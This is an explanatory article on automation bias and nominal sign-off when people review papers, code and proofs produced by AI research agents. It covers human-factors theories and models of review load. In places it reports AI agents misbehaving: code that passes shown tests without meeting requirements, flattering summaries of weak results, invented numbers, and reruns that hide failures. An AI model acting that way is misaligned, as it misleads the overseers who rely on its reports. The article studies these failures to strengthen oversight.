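# Rubber-stamp approval and automation bias in the review of AI-produced research

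## What it means to approve AI-produced research

Rubber-stamp approval, also called nominal sign-off, is approval that a reviewer would have given whether or not the work was sound. Substantive review is checking thorough enough that a flaw would change the decision. Both occur wherever one person answers for someone else's work. The difference has become harder to ignore in research because AI research agents, which carry out steps such as coding, experiments and writing with little human input between them, now produce finished papers and proofs. A human researcher often decides whether to accept the result or send it back.

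AI systems can produce a large volume of research. Pal and Mueller (2026) report in *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* that one agent, the Fully Automated Research System, wrote more than 166 papers in about 417 hours, or roughly one every two and a half hours. In October 2026, the AI company OpenAI released more than 700 AI-written mathematics manuscripts at once. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026) report in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* that, by OpenAI's own count, only about 42% of the main results had a version that a computer can check line by line. How much scrutiny such work can get depends on the verification cost (the time and expertise needed to establish whether an output is correct) and the review load (the amount of work awaiting approval per reviewer in a given period).

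### From question to claim

*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that takes a research idea through 23 stages to a finished paper. One test topic, T10, was how to choose between statistical models when data are scarce. The agent had to compare several forms of cross-validation, which means fitting a model on part of the data and scoring it on the rest. Without human input, it produced a complete-looking manuscript, but its experiment had returned zero bias for all eight strategies, so the paper had nothing to compare. A person could have caught this at several points, but would have had to check something different at each.

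The person first approves the question, which includes the hypothesis and the scope, and needs to settle what would count as an answer. Eigner and colleagues place the first of their four human decisions here. Before anything runs, the researcher states the claims, the conditions for accepting them, and how to read any ambiguous wording. For T10, a useful condition would have been that the experiment fails unless the strategies give distinguishable results.

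The reviewer next has to compare the code with the plan and check whether each condition does something different. A passing test suite is not enough to show this, because code from a language model can pass the tests it was shown without doing what the researcher required. AutoResearchClaw automatically checks for duplicate implementations and hard-coded scores before it uses any computing time, but T10 still collapsed.

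Once the experiment has run, reviewers should inspect the raw log. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), which draws lessons from four attempts at autonomous research, warns that language models tend to read signal into errors and describe mediocre results too favourably, so an agent's summary of its own experiment is a poor substitute for the data. Anyone who opened the T10 results would have seen that all eight values were zero.

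At the analysis stage, the reviewer approves an interpretation, which includes the choice of test, the exclusions, and whether the measurements bear on the question. AutoResearchClaw keeps a register of every number its experiments produce and rejects any manuscript whose results section contains a number not in the register. T10 passed this check even though its zeros were useless, because they were real measurements and the check guards against invented numbers.

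Finally, approval covers the written claim. Eigner and colleagues separate the claim (what the paper states) from the artefact (the script, proof or simulation that is run) and the verdict (the tool's result). A validated tool makes the step from artefact to verdict reliable, but not the step from claim to artefact. Their example is the statement that the largest value of x·e^(−x), for x from zero upwards, is 0.37. The exact maximum is 1/e, or 0.36788…, so the statement is false if 0.37 is exact and true if it is rounded. Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, accepted a disproof of the first reading and a proof of the second. A person who signs off on "verified in Lean" has to know which reading Lean checked and whether it is the one the author meant.

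In practice, sign-off often covers less. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026, *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*) filtered the output of their agent, the AI Scientist, by hand at each stage to prepare three papers for a conference workshop. They chose the three based on whether the idea suited the workshop, whether the code implemented the idea and ran without errors, and whether the formatting was correct. None of these criteria cover whether the conclusions follow from the measurements, although the team reviewed the finished papers separately. *Paper Pilot* (2026), a design for a manuscript-writing system, is stricter. It requires human approval to move forward at every level from scope to final release, and blocks progress if there are faults such as unsupported numbers or untraceable plots.

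A rule requiring human sign-off can establish that someone signed, but not that they reviewed the work. Liu and colleagues ran ten topics under different amounts of supervision and scored the resulting papers from 1 to 10. The papers averaged 4.03 with no human input and 5.19 when a person had to approve every stage. Input at a few chosen points, such as the experiment design, raised the average to 7.27, though that figure excludes two of the ten runs, which produced no valid paper. The trial is small and the developers were testing their own system, but it gives little support to the idea that requiring more approvals leads to more scrutiny.

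One response is to automate all the checking. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) proposes a review process in which automated stages do the verification and human reviewers make the judgements. Eigner and colleagues describe a problem with their own similar scheme that also applies here. If every tool misreads a claim in the same way, the claim will appear sound, and only a person who knows what the author meant will notice the error.

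### Names for the ways review fails

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself, even when contrary evidence is available. A researcher shows automation bias if they have the T10 log open, see the repeated zeros, and approve the paper anyway because it passed the automated checks.

Automation complacency means checking a usually reliable automated system less than its actual failure rate warrants. Suppose an agent's analysis scripts contain a serious bug one time in twenty. A supervisor who read the first thirty scripts line by line and now opens none of them has become complacent, even if the next script is fine. In practice, complacency overlaps with automation bias, because someone who has stopped checking will usually accept whatever the system produces.

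A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an independent test of the AI Scientist in which four of seven manuscripts contained incorrect or invented numbers. A co-author who copied one of those numbers into a submission would make this error. An omission error is missing a problem because an automated system did not flag it. T10 could lead to an omission error because the number check raised no alarm, and a reviewer who waited for one would have missed the empty comparison.

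An escaped error is a flaw that remains in the work after approval, and in a pipeline it can spread. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) gives a hypothetical case in which an AI tool links a small interface change to the wrong problem report and the programmer approves the link without reading it. Later tools then summarise the change in the wrong context and assign reviewers with the wrong expertise.

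Under-reliance, the opposite failing, is rejecting or ignoring correct automated output. Eigner and colleagues had three programs check that 6 divides n³ − n for every natural number n. A direct test in MATLAB, a numerical computing package, returned "Unable to prove", while Lean accepted a general proof. A mathematician who discarded the result because of MATLAB's message would be under-relying.

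### A test for nominal sign-off

A single approval does not reveal whether anyone checked. A set of approvals can, provided someone knows which outputs were flawed. The test is a subtraction:

rejection difference = (share of flawed work rejected) − (share of sound work rejected)

A reviewer whose decisions respond to flaws approves a larger share of sound outputs than of flawed ones. If the two shares are equal, the reviewer would have approved the same number of outputs, on average, however many were flawed. For example, a reviewer who signs off on all 100 outputs in a batch, 20 of them flawed, approves 100% of both the sound and the flawed ones.

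| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Signs everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed outputs rejected (of 20) | 12 (60%) | 5 (25%) | 0 (0%) |
| Sound outputs rejected (of 80) | 8 (10%) | 20 (25%) | 0 (0%) |
| Rejection difference | 50 points | 0 points | 0 points |
| Total rejected | 20 | 25 | 0 |
| Flawed share of what was approved | 8 of 80 (10%) | 15 of 75 (20%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Correct decisions | 84 | 65 | 80 |

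Reviewer B rejects more work than Reviewer A, but B's approval carries no information, because one output in five is flawed both before B's review and among the outputs B approves. A's approval halves that rate. Plain accuracy hides this difference, since someone who approves everything makes 80 correct decisions out of 100, close to A's score. Accuracy can mislead in real data too. Yamada and colleagues compared several reviewers with past conference decisions, and a rule of rejecting every paper agreed with the conference 65% of the time on papers from 2017 to 2024, even though its rejection difference is zero. For human reviewers in an earlier consistency experiment, the error rates in the same comparison imply a difference of about 31 points, although those reviewers were measured against another committee's opinion rather than a list of known flaws.

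Signal detection theory, from psychology, formalizes this by separating sensitivity, or how well someone tells flawed from sound work, from the criterion, or how much evidence of a problem they need before they reject. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies the theory to language models that audit recommendations, and *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) applies it to people overseeing AI advice. Sensitivity is usually written d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the rejection rate for flawed work, F is the rate for sound work, and z converts each rate to a position on a bell curve. Reviewer A has a d′ of about 1.5 and Reviewer B has 0. The plain difference, H − F, is easier to read and doesn't assume a bell curve, but it shifts somewhat when a reviewer of unchanged skill becomes more or less strict.

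In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 participants judged used-car prices with AI advice that was right 75% of the time. In one condition they overrode 43.8% of the wrong advice and 32.2% of the correct advice, a difference of 11.6 points. In another they overrode 35.4% and 22.6%, a difference of 12.8 points. Participants followed the AI noticeably more in the second condition but were hardly any better at telling when to follow it. Someone who looked only at how often they overrode the advice would have seen a large change in behaviour and could easily have mistaken it for a change in judgement.

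The test needs known flaws, which come either from a later audit or from seeded errors, which are flaws added on purpose to measure how often reviewers find them. It also needs enough of them. With only 20 flawed outputs, chance can move the difference by about 20 points either way, so Reviewer B's zero is a rough estimate. The score applies only to the kinds of flaws in the sample, since a reviewer who catches every formatting fault may miss every faulty experiment design.

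Without a test of whether the researcher is checking the work, a high approval rate could mean either that the work is good or that the approvals are nominal. AutoResearchClaw's SmartPause feature uses past approvals to decide when to stop for review. It stops more often at stages where the researcher frequently overrules the agent and continues without review where approval rates stay high. This makes sense if the researcher was checking. If the approvals were nominal, SmartPause skips reviews based on approvals that are not evidence of sound work.

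### Why bias has to be measured on wrong output

Accepting correct output without checking it is not in itself a bias. Suppose an agent is right 95 times in 100, and the researcher, working alone on the same problems, would be right 80 times. Deferring to the agent is then the better policy, and it takes less work. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) distinguish outcome-graded reliance, judged by whether the person accepted the right answers and refused the wrong ones, from strategy-graded reliance, judged by whether the policy was sensible given what the person could know at the time. A researcher who always defers fails on five outputs in 100 by the first standard but may pass on all of them by the second.

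Agreement with a system that is usually right is weak evidence of good judgement. If an agent is right in 95 of 100 outputs, a perfect reviewer would approve 95 and a reviewer who reads nothing would approve all 100. The two differ only on the five wrong outputs. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) makes the general point that the common measures (how often people accept advice, or how far they shift towards it) describe reliance without showing whether it was appropriate. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) counts over-reliance only where the AI was wrong and under-reliance only where it was right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) is stricter, and counts over-reliance only when the person's own first answer was correct and they abandoned it. That is clear evidence of harm from the advice, but the measure fits research review poorly because a reviewer of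 a new experiment seldom has a first answer, since nobody else has run it.

It can be reasonable for a researcher to defer to an AI agent that is usually right, but if they accept everything it produces, their approval adds nothing to the agent's own reliability. An institution that counts the signature as a second check is then relying on the agent alone. For the signature to add something, the reviewer needs a practical way to identify wrong outputs. Fok and Weld illustrate this with mazes. If the AI reports only that a maze has a way out, a person must solve the maze or trust the answer, but if it draws the path, anyone can check it by following it. Most of the explanations in the studies they reviewed described how the system had reached its answer without making the answer easier to verify.

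### What the evidence can show

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research synthesis by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), treats automation bias as a risk to human autonomy. It describes omission and commission errors in aviation and monitoring tasks, and finds similar patterns in AI-assisted work, including medical diagnosis. Its main example is a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they held favourable views of AI. Bengio and colleagues add that the size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how far people are accountable for the outcome. They list remedies including "reliance drills", exercises that organisations can use to monitor their staff for over-reliance. Neither their discussion of automation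 bias nor much of the other evidence covers scientists signing off on AI-produced research.

Controlled experiments come closest to measuring the rejection difference, because the experimenter knows which outputs are wrong. Participants have included pilots, clinicians and people checking AI-generated text or code. But the sessions tend to be short, and a participant who accepts a bad answer has less to lose than a scientist who publishes one. Routine records from cockpits, hospitals, insurers and code repositories cover large numbers of real decisions, and can show how quickly people approve or how often they approve without comment (silent approval). These records rarely show which approved items were flawed, so a low rate of overruling could mean that the system is good or that reviewers aren't checking its work.

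Audits of AI-written papers and proofs directly count the errors that got past review, but they don't show whether a reviewer looked and missed an error or never looked. Peer-review data show what happens to human reviewers as submissions multiply, usually without a reliable record of which papers were unsound. Theories of why checking declines and simple models of review load predict when approval should start to lose its meaning. Those predictions must be tested against the other evidence. Surveys and first-hand accounts describe the setting most directly, including how much of a laboratory's research AI now leads, but they depend on researchers' own reports of how carefully they checked.

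## Theories of why people stop checking reliable automation

Most theories of why checking declines come from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. They began with control rooms and cockpits, where an operator watches a process as it runs. A researcher who approves an AI agent's experiments usually judges finished work, and can spend a day on it if their schedule allows. Some of the theories apply to this kind of review better than others.

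### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes an engineer who thinks the human operator is unreliable and tries to eliminate the role by automating as much of the plant as possible. The operator still has to do the rest, which includes monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge argues that automation makes people worse at both tasks.

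The skill needed to take over from automation fades without use. After a long period of only watching, an experienced operator who could once move a process to a new level in a few smooth actions may overshoot and have to correct, as an inexperienced operator does. But operators tend to be called on to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which demands more skill than normal running. Knowledge of the process also fades, because people easily recall what they use often, and they come to understand a plant by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

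An operator who has to step in quickly at an automated plant also lacks a current picture of the process. Manual operators sometimes built one by coming into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing.

Monitoring is harder than it looks. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. An alarm can replace constant watching, but somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken, and an operator who has seen it work for years won't be checking. Plants traditionally made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can copy down a reading without noticing what it is.

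Bainbridge's most serious irony is that a company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator does, and then asks the operator to check those decisions. If the computer weighs more variables, and does so faster, the operator cannot follow its reasoning in real time and can only judge whether the outcome seems acceptable. That is a weak test if the company automated because human judgement was inadequate. Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor has "an impossible task".

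Much of Bainbridge's argument also applies to research. A blog post, *AI and the ironies of automation*, applies it to office work that AI agents do under a human monitor. A scientist who has not written an analysis for two years may lose the sense of where analyses usually go wrong. Hollnagel and Dekker (2025), in *The Ironies of Human Factors*, read Bainbridge as saying that unskilled monitors would not know what they were looking at, or what to look for. The scientist also sees only the agent's finished result, not its abandoned attempts. A reviewer can complete a sign-off form without checking the work, just as an operator can write numbers in a log without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also pointed out that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until the problem is out of hand. An agent that reruns a failing experiment until one version succeeds could hide a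 fault in a similar way.

The argument about real time applies less well to research, because nobody has to check an experiment as fast as the agent ran it. The logs persist, and someone can repeat the run. Some results are also much easier to check than to find. For example, a counterexample to a conjecture may take months to find but only a minute to confirm. Bainbridge's argument therefore implies that scientists will gradually lose the ability to review, with the worst effects among those who trained after agents had taken over the routine work. Review becomes impossible in her original sense only when results arrive faster than the reviewer can read them, or when the method is beyond the reviewer's competence.

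Her remedies give up some of the benefits of automation. If a person must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to use methods and a pace that the person can follow, even when that is technically inefficient. An AI research agent would lose some of the speed that made it attractive. She also suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short time each shift, which for a scientist would mean still running some experiments personally. The most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

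### Misuse, disuse and abuse

Bainbridge explained why a monitor may be unable to do the job. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, looked at a wider range of behaviour, including cases where people reject automation that would have helped them. They distinguished four terms:

- *Use* is the voluntary switching on or off of automation.
- *Misuse* is over-reliance, which leads people to monitor badly or make biased decisions.
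- *Disuse* is the neglect of automation that would help, often after too many false alarms.
- *Abuse* is a fault of designers and managers, who automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance.

Automation bias and automation complacency both fall under misuse, and under-reliance is close to disuse. The scheme adds abuse, which puts part of the cause outside the reviewer. Parasuraman and Riley describe abuse as making the operator's role a by-product of the automation, and it can encourage both misuse and disuse. A laboratory that triples its agents and leaves the same two people to approve the output would fit this description. The scheme predicts poor review there even if both people are conscientious.

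The paper lists factors that affect monitoring, including workload, the automation's reliability and consistency, and how clearly it displays its own state. On that basis, a researcher will check least when busy, after a long, consistent run of good results, and when weakly supported results look the same as well-supported ones, as they do when an agent writes up every finding in the same confident prose.

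When real faults are rare, even a good fault detector raises mostly false alarms, and people learn to ignore it. A researcher could therefore dismiss a correct warning from an automated checker (disuse) and approve the agent's flawed paper (misuse). Parasuraman and Riley's framework is more useful for classifying such failures than for predicting them. They say that interactions between factors and large differences between individuals make it hard to predict who will use automation and when.

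Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, adopted the terms misuse and disuse and added motivation to the explanation. People tend to put in less effort when a group shares responsibility for a product, and a person paired with a machine may do the same. In a pipeline with several layers of checking, a reviewer who knows that a test suite, a citation checker and a co-author will also check the manuscript would then have a reason to read it less closely. If everyone reasons that way, each extra layer gives less protection than its designers expect.

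### Trust and calibration

In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) attributed much of the misuse and disuse of automation to people's trust in it. They defined trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is exposed to harm. Their example of misuse is the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who failed to intervene after its navigation system malfunctioned. Operators in some paper mills showed disuse when they rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits.

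Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Too much trust leads to misuse and too little to disuse. Lee and See added resolution, which is how much trust changes when capability changes, and specificity, which is how much trust attaches to a particular component or moment instead of the whole system. Suppose an agent is excellent at plotting data and poor at designing controls. A researcher who gives it middling trust for everything may be about right on average, but will waste time checking the plots and miss the faulty controls.

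People adjust their trust in a system as they use it and see how it performs. Trust can stay too low, because someone who never uses a system doesn't learn how good it has become. It can also stay too high when feedback is poor, and feedback in research is uneven. A crash in the code is obvious at once, but a wrong conclusion may come to light a year later, when another group fails to reproduce it, or never. The theory therefore predicts that researchers will judge fairly accurately whether an agent's code runs and much less accurately whether its conclusions follow. If resolution is low, meaning that trust doesn't closely track differences in capability, researchers will trust the conclusions more because the code works.

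In Lee and See's account, how much people rely on a system depends on their workload, the effort of engaging it and their confidence in their own ability, as well as their trust in it. A scientist with a deadline can distrust a result and still approve it, so a questionnaire about trust in an agent may not predict how carefully the respondent reads its output.

### Attention and the feedback loop

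Researchers had mostly studied complacency in people monitoring a process separately from automation bias in people taking advice. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed both literatures and argued that complacency and automation bias overlap because both depend on how a person allocates attention.

Their model begins with "complacency potential", a person's readiness to leave things to the automation. It depends partly on the person, including experience and attitudes to technology, and partly on the system, including its reliability and consistency. Whether this readiness affects behaviour depends on the circumstances. When other tasks compete for attention, or the person is tired or unmotivated, attention shifts away from the evidence that would show whether the automation is right.

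This can happen because the person doesn't look at the evidence, which is complacency in the usual sense, or because the person looks at it but gives it too little weight or doesn't realize that it contradicts the automation. With the T10 experiment, one approver might never open the log, and another might scroll past its zeros. The distinction affects the remedy, since software that forces the reviewer to open the log might help only the first approver.

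Experiments can partly separate complacency from automation bias. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues had people repeatedly use automation that worked, then studied its first failure, which was either wrong advice or missing advice. They linked wrong advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency. A shared cause in attention therefore doesn't mean the two are equally severe.

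Skipping a check usually saves effort without visible harm, because the automation is right most of the time. Each unchecked success raises the person's complacency potential, which makes them more likely to skip the next check. Parasuraman and Manzey compare this feedback loop to learned carelessness, an idea from psychology in which people grow careless because their carelessness has gone unpunished. A failure that the person notices lowers their trust and brings back some of the checking.

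The supervisor in the earlier example, whose agent writes a seriously flawed script one time in twenty, has read thirty scripts and skips one because of a meeting. That script is probably sound. Even if the supervisor skips ten in a row, there is about a 60% chance that all ten are sound, and seeing no trouble after ten skipped checks gives the supervisor some reason to think the checks are unnecessary. A supervisor can stop reviewing in this way without being lazy or deciding to stop.

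The loop could be more dangerous in research than in the settings for which Parasuraman and Manzey designed it. In a control room, a failure that the operator misses often becomes obvious when the process goes wrong, but a flawed analysis can be published without anyone noticing the flaw. The supervisor would then count some failures as successes and would seldom see the failures that should restore checking. This is an inference from the model, which predicts that checking should fall with each apparently successful approval, recover after a discovered error, and recover less where errors take longer to surface. The model doesn't give a rate of decline.

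Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice did not overcome it, which suggests that seniority is a poor safeguard. They also concluded that complacency arises under multiple-task load, when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Taken strictly, this predicts that a scientist will check an agent's work well with nothing else to do, but badly while also teaching and writing a grant application.

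Young and Stanton, in *Attention and automation*, proposed a rival account in which attentional capacity shrinks when mental workload falls. A person with too little to do then has less attention to give when a problem appears. On this theory, having a researcher do nothing but approve agent output all day might make review worse, at least if approving takes little thought. A laboratory could test the two accounts by varying how much other work its reviewers have.

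### When checking costs too much

The attentional model relies heavily on competing tasks to explain why people stop checking automation. Lyell and Coiera (2017) tested this explanation in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, a review of 40 studies from human factors and health care. They rated each task for verification complexity, which is roughly how much a person must find and hold in mind to check the automation. They found automation bias even in people doing a single task, contrary to the usual view. Those single tasks typically involved diagnosis rather than monitoring and were hard to verify.

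Lyell and Coiera attribute automation bias to cognitive load, the mental effort that a decision demands. Both a second task and a difficult check add to this load. If checking the advice takes almost as much effort as doing the work unaided, people are tempted to accept it even when they can work without interruptions.

On this account, reviewers should rely on the AI more as its research becomes harder to verify. To check an agent's experiment, a person may have to read the code, reconstruct why it excluded certain data, know how the statistical test behaves in small samples, and keep all of this in mind while reading the conclusion. Reliance should also vary within a single paper. A reviewer will probably correct the axis labels and the reference list, which are easy to check, but pass over the choice of control condition, which is harder. The remaining errors would then be concentrated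 in the parts that most affect whether the conclusion is true. A reviewer could make many small corrections and still approve the main claim without properly checking it.

The account also suggests that it is better to make work easier to check than to tell people to be more careful. In Fok and Weld's maze, for example, the drawn path makes checking easier.

The evidence for this account has weaknesses. Lyell and Coiera describe a fragmented literature in which studies differ widely in how they report the bias. Few studies reported the statistical significance of the effect against a control group, so people might have made some of the errors without automation. Researchers also have no agreed measure of complexity, so "hard to verify" may mean different things in different studies.

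In *Automation Bias in Electronic Prescribing*, Lyell and colleagues (2017) tested their prediction that more complex prescribing tasks and interruptions would increase errors, and found that neither had any effect. This weakens the general claim that complexity drives automation bias. The implications for research are less clear, because an easy and a difficult prescription may differ much less than a plotting script and a new proof. The paper also concludes that clinicians need to verify advice to tell when it is correct, but that interventions to encourage verification had so far had little success.

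Approving work that the reviewer is unable to verify is a different problem from failing to check work that they could. Lyell and Coiera included only studies in which participants could have checked the automation and done the task by hand, so their findings cover people who could have found the error and didn't. A biologist who approves an agent's proof in an unfamiliar branch of mathematics can't check it themselves. They can still ask for an outside expert or a formal verification, or refuse to sign. If they approve it anyway, they have to rely on indirect signs, such as whether the tests passed and how the agent did last time. Their approval may be nominal without being a case of automation bias.

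### Whether complacency is a real construct

The theories described so far assume that an observer can recognise complacency. Moray and Inagaki, in *Attention and Complacency* (2000), objected that a missed fault does not prove it. An operator with twenty instruments can look at only one at a time, so even one who divides attention perfectly will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a needle moves. To show complacency, an experimenter has to work out the optimal rate of checking and show that the operator checked less often. Moray and Inagaki call an operator who checks more often than the optimum sceptical, and the extra checking takes time from other work.

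By Parasuraman and Manzey's definition, complacency requires a person monitoring automation, a rate of monitoring below some standard or optimal value, and an observable effect on performance. They pointed to experiments with decision aids in which the experimenter knows exactly which readings a person must open to verify the advice. Those readings set the standard, so participants who open fewer fall short of it whether or not they make an error.

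*Human factors and folk models* (Dekker and Hollnagel, 2004) made a broader attack, calling complacency a folk model, meaning an everyday notion that passes for a scientific explanation. It argued that the concept replaces one label with another instead of breaking behaviour into things researchers can measure, that it cannot be falsified, and that people apply it to situations it wasn't developed for. The explanation easily becomes circular. Complacency is given as the reason the reviewer missed the zeros, but the evidence of complacency is that the reviewer missed them. Dekker and Hollnagel wanted researchers to pay less attention to inferred states of mind and more to the characteristics of performance.

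Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) answered this line of criticism in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation*. They argued that the three constructs in the title are falsifiable, can be measured through behaviour, physiology and self-ratings, and help predict performance in complex systems. Their reply defends trust, which Lee and See's account relies on, more directly than complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey extended the defence to complacency, mainly by linking complacency to how often people sample information.

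Both sides have a good point, and they seem to be discussing somewhat different uses of "complacency". The objection is strong against an accident report that names complacency as the cause without explaining further. It is weaker against a definition that compares a specified rate of checking with a standard, because a study can find that people met the standard. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) add a practical reason to be careful with this term and with "over-reliance" and "automation bias". Several mechanisms can produce the same missed error, and a label that suggests too much trust may lead an organisation to prescribe training when the cause is something else.

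For a researcher who approves experiments, the critics' position has direct consequences. A laboratory that follows Dekker and Hollnagel would record which files the reviewer opened and whether decisions differed between sound and flawed work. It would not ask whether the reviewer felt complacent. A laboratory that follows Moray and Inagaki would also need a standard. For finished output, a reasonable one is that a check is worth making when:

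(chance of a flaw) × (chance that the check finds it) × (cost of letting it through) > (cost of the check)

Technical difficulty raises the right-hand side and lowers the second term on the left. For a sufficiently difficult result, the best policy for a busy reviewer could be not to check at all, and Moray and Inagaki would have no grounds to call that reviewer complacent. The approval would still not be evidence that the work was sound. The reviewer spends the time on checking, while much of the harm from a missed error falls on other scientists who build on the result. A rate of checking that is optimal for the reviewer can therefore be too low for everyone else.

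## A worked model of review when output outgrows checking time

Whether a check is worth making depends on how much time it takes and what it might prevent. A reviewer with a queue of outputs also has to divide limited hours among them. A small model can show how approval becomes weaker evidence that an output is sound as the queue grows. Its values are invented, so the results illustrate a mechanism and don't estimate any laboratory's error rate.

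### Volume and escaped errors

A reviewer has T hours to check N outputs from an AI research agent and divides the time evenly. A share p of the outputs has a flaw. If an output has one, t hours of checking will find it with probability

1 − e^(−t/τ)

Here τ (tau) is a number of hours that rises with technical difficulty. After τ hours the reviewer has a 63% chance of having found the flaw, and after 2τ hours an 86% chance, so each extra hour adds less than the one before. The reviewer rejects outputs in which they find a flaw and approves the rest. The expected number of escaped errors is then

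N × p × e^(−T/(Nτ))

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses the same detection law in a model of how much time AI saves. The law comes from search theory, where Koopman used it in 1946 to describe a steady searcher who doesn't know where the target is likely to be.

With T = 20 hours, τ = 2 hours and p = 0.2, the model gives these results:

| Outputs | Hours each | Share of flaws found | Flaws found | Escaped errors | Flawed share of approvals |
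|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 86% | 0.86 | 0.14 | 3% |
| 10 | 2 | 63% | 1.26 | 0.74 | 8% |
| 20 | 1 | 39% | 1.57 | 2.4 | 13% |
| 50 | 0.4 | 18% | 1.81 | 8.2 | 17% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 10% | 1.90 | 18.1 | 18% |

Going from 5 outputs to 50 multiplies the number of missed errors by about sixty, because there are ten times as many errors and the reviewer misses 82% of them instead of 14%.

The reviewer works equally hard in every row and finds more flaws as the queue grows, up to a maximum of two. A laboratory that counted the errors its reviewers caught would see an improvement while the reviewers' approvals became less informative. Because this reviewer never rejects sound work, the rejection difference equals the share of flaws found, and it falls from 86 points to 18. It drops below 50 points at 15 outputs, but there is no sharp boundary at which approval becomes nominal.

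A more accurate agent may not solve the problem. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for governing AI output, points out that better accuracy lowers the share of flawed outputs but can raise their number. Suppose the flaw rate in the worked model halves to 10%, and the laboratory responds by producing 100 outputs instead of 50. Escaped errors then rise from 8.2 to 9.0. *Flow-by-Flow* proposes capping the load that enters review in each period, without trying to judge which outputs are correct.

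Research agents could produce far more output than the table shows. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, estimates that 10,000 agents would produce about a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, roughly 10,000 times what 1,000 full-time researchers could read. Much of this output would be intermediate reasoning that nobody needs to read in full, but people would still have to rely on summaries for nearly all of it.

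### Harder work

Doubling τ to 4 hours reduces the share of flaws found by the same amount as doubling the number of outputs would, because the formula depends on N and τ only through their product. With 5 outputs, detection falls from 86% to 63%, and escaped errors rise from 0.14 to 0.37. With 50 outputs, detection falls from 18% to 10%, and escaped errors rise from 8.2 to 9.0. Greater difficulty therefore increases escaped errors by a larger proportion when reviewers had enough time to begin with, because overloaded reviewers were already missing most of the flaws.

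Some checks need no human time. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, models the share of work that gets checked when machines can do part of the checking:

share checked = m + (1 − m) × (human capacity ÷ human checking required)

Here m is the share of output that mechanical checks can cover, and the formula applies when people can't keep up with the rest. If m is 0.2 and people have time for half of what remains, 60% gets checked. If volume doubles and people have no more time, the share falls to 40%. If mechanical checks can cover everything, volume doesn't affect the share checked. For AI-produced research, this suggests that test suites and proof checkers will keep covering their share as output grows, while people will check a smaller share of questions such as whether an experiment bears on its hypothesis.

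### The cost of understanding an output

In the basic model, a reviewer can start finding flaws in the first minute. In practice, they first have to work out what the experiment was and how the code is organised. Suppose this takes half an hour per output, and only the time after that counts towards detection.

With 50 outputs, a reviewer who divides 20 hours evenly has 0.4 hours for each, never finishes understanding any of them, and catches nothing. If they give four hours to each of five outputs and ignore the other 45, they catch about 0.8 errors. Checking 11 outputs less thoroughly would catch about 1.1. Dividing the time evenly was the best policy in the basic model because the first minutes on any output were the most productive. Here, the reviewer must first spend a fixed amount of time understanding an output before they can catch any errors in it.

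The laboratory then has to decide what to do with the 45 unread outputs. If it approves them, about 9.2 of the 10 expected flaws escape. If it holds them back, only about 0.2 escape, but it loses the use of about 36 sound outputs. Fourie's *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation* models a similar choice for papers that experts have no time to read. Rejecting them keeps the approved pool cleaner than passing them through a faster but weaker screening tool. But the good unread papers then raise the quality of the unapproved pool, which can make approval less valuable as a signal.

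A quick first sort could help reviewers choose which outputs to read. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) models a peer-review system in which reviewers rank short summaries and give full reviews to fewer papers. The quick sort doesn't have to be very accurate to be useful, because a single full review in that model correlates only about 0.54 with a paper's quality. But nobody has measured how much accuracy people lose by judging summaries, and the model leaves out low-effort submissions. Sorting by summary would also work poorly when an AI agent's summary hides the flaw, as a confident account of the T10 experiment would.

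### When a reviewer stops checking

Even a reviewer with plenty of time may decide that checking isn't worth it, because a check saves time overall only if it is expected to prevent more hours of work than it takes. Suppose an escaped error causes 40 hours of later work, and a two-hour check finds 63% of flaws (τ = 2). The check is then worthwhile only if the agent's failure rate is above 2 ÷ (40 × 0.63), or about 7.9%.

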